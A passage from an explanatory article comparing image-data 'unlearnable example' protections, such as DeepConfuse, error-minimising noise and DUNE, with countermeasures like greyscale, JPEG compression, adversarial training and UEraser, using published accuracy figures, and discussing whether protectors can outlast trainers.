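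This method takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each of the ten search steps needs a forward and backward pass through the network. It also lowers accuracy, even when the images are clean. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy dropped from 76.13% to 47.91%, and they expect protected images to lower it further.

That is a loss of 28 points, the same loss that gradient alignment at 8/255 caused for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a trainer facing gradient alignment on a collection like ImageNet might gain little or nothing from adversarial training.

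A protector can also prepare for adversarial training by using it on the surrogate while computing the noise, as robust error-minimising noise, a 2022 method, does. Its results depend on the test. After adversarial training with a bound of 8/255, Qin and colleagues measured 77.46% accuracy, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 59.12% in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*.

### Greyscale, JPEG and other processing

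Processing the images before training takes much less computation. Liu and colleagues' *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested simple compression on 12 protection methods, including DeepConfuse and TensorClog but not random noise or gradient alignment. All 12 were vulnerable, and compression restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average. These results challenged the belief that protective perturbations had no practical countermeasure.

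APBench, by Qin and colleagues, includes these compressions but only one of the four early methods, DeepConfuse. The DeepConfuse perturbations came from the generator that Feng and colleagues released. All figures are for ResNet-18, which reached 94.32% accuracy when trained on clean images.

| Countermeasure | DeepConfuse | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.19% | 20.78% | 6.27% |
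| Cutout (erasing part of each image) | 19.94% | 18.79% | 9.88% |
| CutMix (pasting in part of another image) | 17.91% | 22.28% | 14.21% |
| Mixup (blending two images) | 25.07% | 31.14% | 15.46% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 16.10% | 14.71% | 7.88% |
| Four brightness levels per colour | 67.73% | 37.94% | 70.75% |
| Greyscale | 85.55% | 92.03% | 11.01% |
| JPEG at quality 10 | 83.57% | 80.72% | 84.08% |
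| Restoration with a diffusion model | 82.10% | 75.62% | 87.75% |
| Adversarial training | 76.85% | 82.51% | 79.92% |
| UEraser-Max | 92.17% | 93.61% | 79.05% |

Converting the images to greyscale undoes most of DeepConfuse's protection and takes almost no computation. It probably works because it merges each pixel's three colour values into one. If a pattern raises red and lowers blue, for example, much of the change cancels out.

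JPEG compression helps against adversarial poisoning. It splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine variation, and rounds the fine variation most heavily. Liu and colleagues link the best compression for each protection method to the kind of surrogate the protector used, and the APBench figures fit this. Greyscale works well against DeepConfuse and error-minimising noise, whose surrogates are still being trained, but hardly helps against adversarial poisoning, whose surrogate has finished training. Gradient alignment also uses a finished surrogate, so JPEG seems the better choice against it, though neither paper tests this.

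Smoothing did little against gradient alignment, but this is only weak evidence against that guess, because smoothing also did little against adversarial poisoning, where JPEG compression raised accuracy to 84.08%.

Reducing each colour to four brightness levels works less well against DeepConfuse. The levels are 85 units apart, so rounding erases most changes of 8 units. But if brightness values are evenly spread, a change of 8 units pushes about 9% of them across a rounding boundary. Those values change by a full 85 units, so part of the pattern survives in a coarser form.

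The smoothing row in APBench is misleading. It lists a standard deviation of 0.1. If that is in pixels, each neighbouring pixel gets a weight of about $e^{-50}$ relative to the centre, which leaves the image practically unchanged, so the row doesn't show how well stronger smoothing works.

Strong JPEG compression also damages the photographs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that compression at quality 10 lowered a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on clean data from 84.10% to 73.95%. When Liu and colleagues tested TensorClog at 8/255, ResNet-18 still reached 88.70%. That leaves so little accuracy to recover that a trainer might well lose more from the compression than from the protection.

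A trainer can restore the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The trainer adds some noise to each picture and then uses the model to clean it up. This also removes much of the pattern, but it requires a model already trained on suitable images.

Results on small photographs may not carry over to larger ones. On 100 ImageNet classes protected with error-minimising noise, Qin and colleagues recovered only 31.73% accuracy with JPEG compression and 44.07% with UEraser-Max, compared with 72.44% from training on clean images. They did not test DeepConfuse on this dataset.

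### Stronger augmentation

The cropping and mirroring in ordinary training do little damage to most protective patterns, and the table shows that adding Cutout, CutMix or Mixup helps little. UEraser-Max uses much stronger distortions, such as uneven changes of brightness and contrast and random swaps of the colour channels. It makes five distorted versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A pattern that still identifies the class keeps the loss low, so the version chosen tends to be one in which the distortion has damaged the pattern. Against DeepConfuse, UEraser-Max reaches 92.17% accuracy, only about two points below training on clean images.

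Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to find the distortions automatically. They trained a surrogate model on the protected images until it relied on the pattern. They then fixed its weights and used gradients to find combinations of up to 18 operations that raised its loss, with penalties for changing the picture too much. The loss rises sharply only when an operation breaks the pattern.

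Their search used a surrogate trained on error-minimising noise, and they applied the resulting combinations to DeepConfuse unchanged:

| Augmentation against DeepConfuse | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 70.34% | 78.48% | 78.87% |
| Random choice from the same operations | 90.44% | 89.94% | 80.77% |
| UEraser's fixed operations | 89.66% | 90.99% | 88.33% |

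The guided search did worst on all three networks. Dang and colleagues attribute such failures to the search having specialised in a different kind of pattern. They also write that UEraser beat both alternatives on every protection outside the search, but random choice did slightly better than UEraser against DeepConfuse on ResNet-18.

A trainer can use random distortions against DeepConfuse without knowing how it works. The distortions brought ResNet-18's accuracy to within about four points of the 94.78% it reached after clean training. Dang and colleagues did not test the other three early methods.

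Wang and colleagues tested a method they label URP, from Tao and colleagues, which is probably class-wise random noise. It held ResNet-18 to 17.89% accuracy when the trainer used no countermeasures. UEraser raised that to 90.23%, adversarial training to 84.72%, JPEG to 81.09% and greyscale to 60.94%. Filtering out the directions that a linear classifier finds gave 89.39%, close to what Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found for class-wise random noise. URP was the least robust of 13 protections when averaged over all of Wang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18.

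### Early stopping and clean images

Early stopping works when a network learns something about the photographs before it starts to rely on the pattern. Accuracy has a clear early peak with class-wise random noise, and it also peaks early with DeepConfuse. It may well do the same with gradient alignment, because that pattern probably has little effect early in training, but Fowl and colleagues did not include early stopping among their countermeasures.

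A trainer who has the clean labelled images needed to find the peak may do better to train on them directly. In the adversarial poisoning paper, Fowl and colleagues mixed clean and protected images in different proportions and compared the result with training on the clean images alone:

| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean only | CIFAR-10, mixture | ImageNet, clean only | ImageNet, mixture |
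|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Adding protected images to the training set helps a little when the trainer has few clean images and does slight harm when the trainer has many. The trainer can avoid that harm by leaving the protected images out. Training on only the clean 10% of CIFAR-10 does almost as well as adversarial training on 50,000 adversarially poisoned images.

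Other researchers have tested two of the early methods, DeepConfuse and class-wise random noise, with such mixtures, and clean images weakened the protection in both cases. Neither paper by Fowl and colleagues reports a mixture test for gradient alignment or TensorClog.

In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a protection for this situation. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given source of data. It is high when similar images often have different labels. Their method estimates it by comparing each image with its neighbours in the dataset, then changes the images within the bound to raise the estimate. This makes the classes harder to separate instead of adding a shortcut.

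A model trained on only a clean half of the CIFAR-10 images reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with an existing protection raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding it with the new protection lowered accuracy to 69.68%. A trainer who knows which images are clean can discard the rest and return to 91.16%, so the new protection depends on the trainer being unable to tell protected images from clean ones.

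The proof behind the title guarantees only that the estimated Bayes error of the altered images will not fall. It doesn't set a minimum increase or bound the trained network's accuracy on clean photographs.

### Starting from a pretrained network

A pretrained network already has features that separate cats from ships, so it may learn from a photograph's content as easily as from the added pattern. Li and colleagues tested this with error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 16.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but one pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82%. Accuracy fell at each step as they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, which is good evidence that the pretrained features were responsible.

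Other protections failed more completely. With transferable unlearnable examples, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.72% accuracy, compared with 84.10% on clean data. The generator method of Liu, Wang and Gao, which is closely related to DeepConfuse, limited the same network to 23.17%, but a pretrained ResNet-50 still reached 71.42%.

Li and colleagues' main comparison includes six baselines, but none of the four early methods. Hapuarachchi and Xiong's test with pretraining is more informative about DeepConfuse, which did comparatively well in it. Shen and colleagues designed TensorClog for a frozen pretrained network, whereas Li and colleagues let the trainer adjust every layer.

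A trainer whose ordinary training has failed can also switch to contrastive learning, as *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* warns.

### Protections designed to survive

Li and colleagues also propose a protection against pretrained networks, called BAIT, which uses one pattern per class. For example, the protector adds the ship pattern to a picture of a cat and adjusts the pattern until a pretrained surrogate classifies the picture as a ship. This is meant to make the pattern override whatever the picture contains. Before each adjustment, the protector trains the surrogate for one step on correctly matched images and patterns, much like the pseudo-update in DeepConfuse.

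BAIT held the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%. Using a pretrained surrogate to generate error-minimising noise had lowered accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%, so most of BAIT's improvement must come from its new objective. JPEG compression had little effect down to quality 30, but at quality 10 accuracy rose to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way.

Li and colleagues answer that compression this strong leaves obvious visual artefacts. These matter to someone who wants to look at the pictures, but a trainer only needs the network to work, and after this compression the protection lowers its accuracy by just six points.

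Wang and colleagues' protection, DUNE, changes each image in two ways. It adds a pattern, limited to 8/255, that moves the image towards a fixed wrong class, much as class-targeted adversarial poisoning does. It also shifts the overall level of red, green and blue by amounts that depend on the class. The protector limits this colour shift with measures of visual similarity rather than the 8/255 bound, and computes both changes with five saved surrogates.

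| Countermeasure | DUNE, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| None | 13.26% |
| Greyscale | 10.18% |
| UEraser | 19.55% |
| Adversarial training | 24.96% |
| JPEG | 28.88% |
| Diffusion-based restoration | 57.49% |

These figures are much lower than those for most older methods. The colour shift seems to account for most of the protection against adversarial training and JPEG. Without it, accuracy was 77.50% under adversarial training and 80.65% under JPEG, even with all five surrogates. A possible explanation is that the inequality for adversarial training no longer applies once the total change exceeds the trainer's bound.

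DUNE is therefore more robust partly because it is allowed to change the images more. A trainer can also target its colour shift. When Wang and colleagues adjusted each image's colour channels to a common scale before applying JPEG, accuracy rose to 67.97%. The 12 rival methods they tested include what is probably class-wise random noise, but not TensorClog, DeepConfuse or gradient alignment.

### Who moves last

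Each of these new protections is designed against countermeasures that already exist. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that protectors cannot win this contest with trainers, and Liu and colleagues discuss this argument in connection with compression. A protector chooses the perturbation once, before release, and it then has to work against every network and countermeasure developed later. The trainer can keep the scraped copies and wait for a method that works. Replacing the pictures online with better-protected versions does not change those copies.

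For example, an owner who used DeepConfuse in 2019 could not have revised the released images when Liu and colleagues published their compression results in 2023. The trainer didn't need new technology, because greyscale conversion was already available in 2019, although researchers had not yet shown that it worked.

How much this matters depends on how long the images need protection. A person's face remains recognisable for decades, so a countermeasure that arrives five years later can still do harm. A company that wants to keep a lead over a competitor may need only two years of protection.

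One reply is that a protection can be useful even if trainers can break it. If it makes training require more computation or produce a less accurate model, some trainers will look for other data. Fowl and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training as a poor solution for the trainer because it requires more computation and lowers accuracy. These drawbacks are considerable on ImageNet.

But a trainer needs only the countermeasure that works with the least computation, which for DeepConfuse is greyscale conversion. It loses about nine points of accuracy. UEraser-Max takes more computation but reduces the loss to about two points. A trainer who doesn't know which protection an owner used can try several countermeasures and keep the one that does best on a small set of clean images.

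Protecting images may take more computation than undoing the protection. Protecting CIFAR-10 with DeepConfuse or gradient alignment takes days of GPU time, whereas a trainer can convert the same images to greyscale or JPEG on an ordinary computer. The reply is more convincing for trainers who scrape many sources without checking them, since they may never find out why their network does badly on some classes. It is also more convincing for large images, where the countermeasures tested so far recover less of the lost accuracy.
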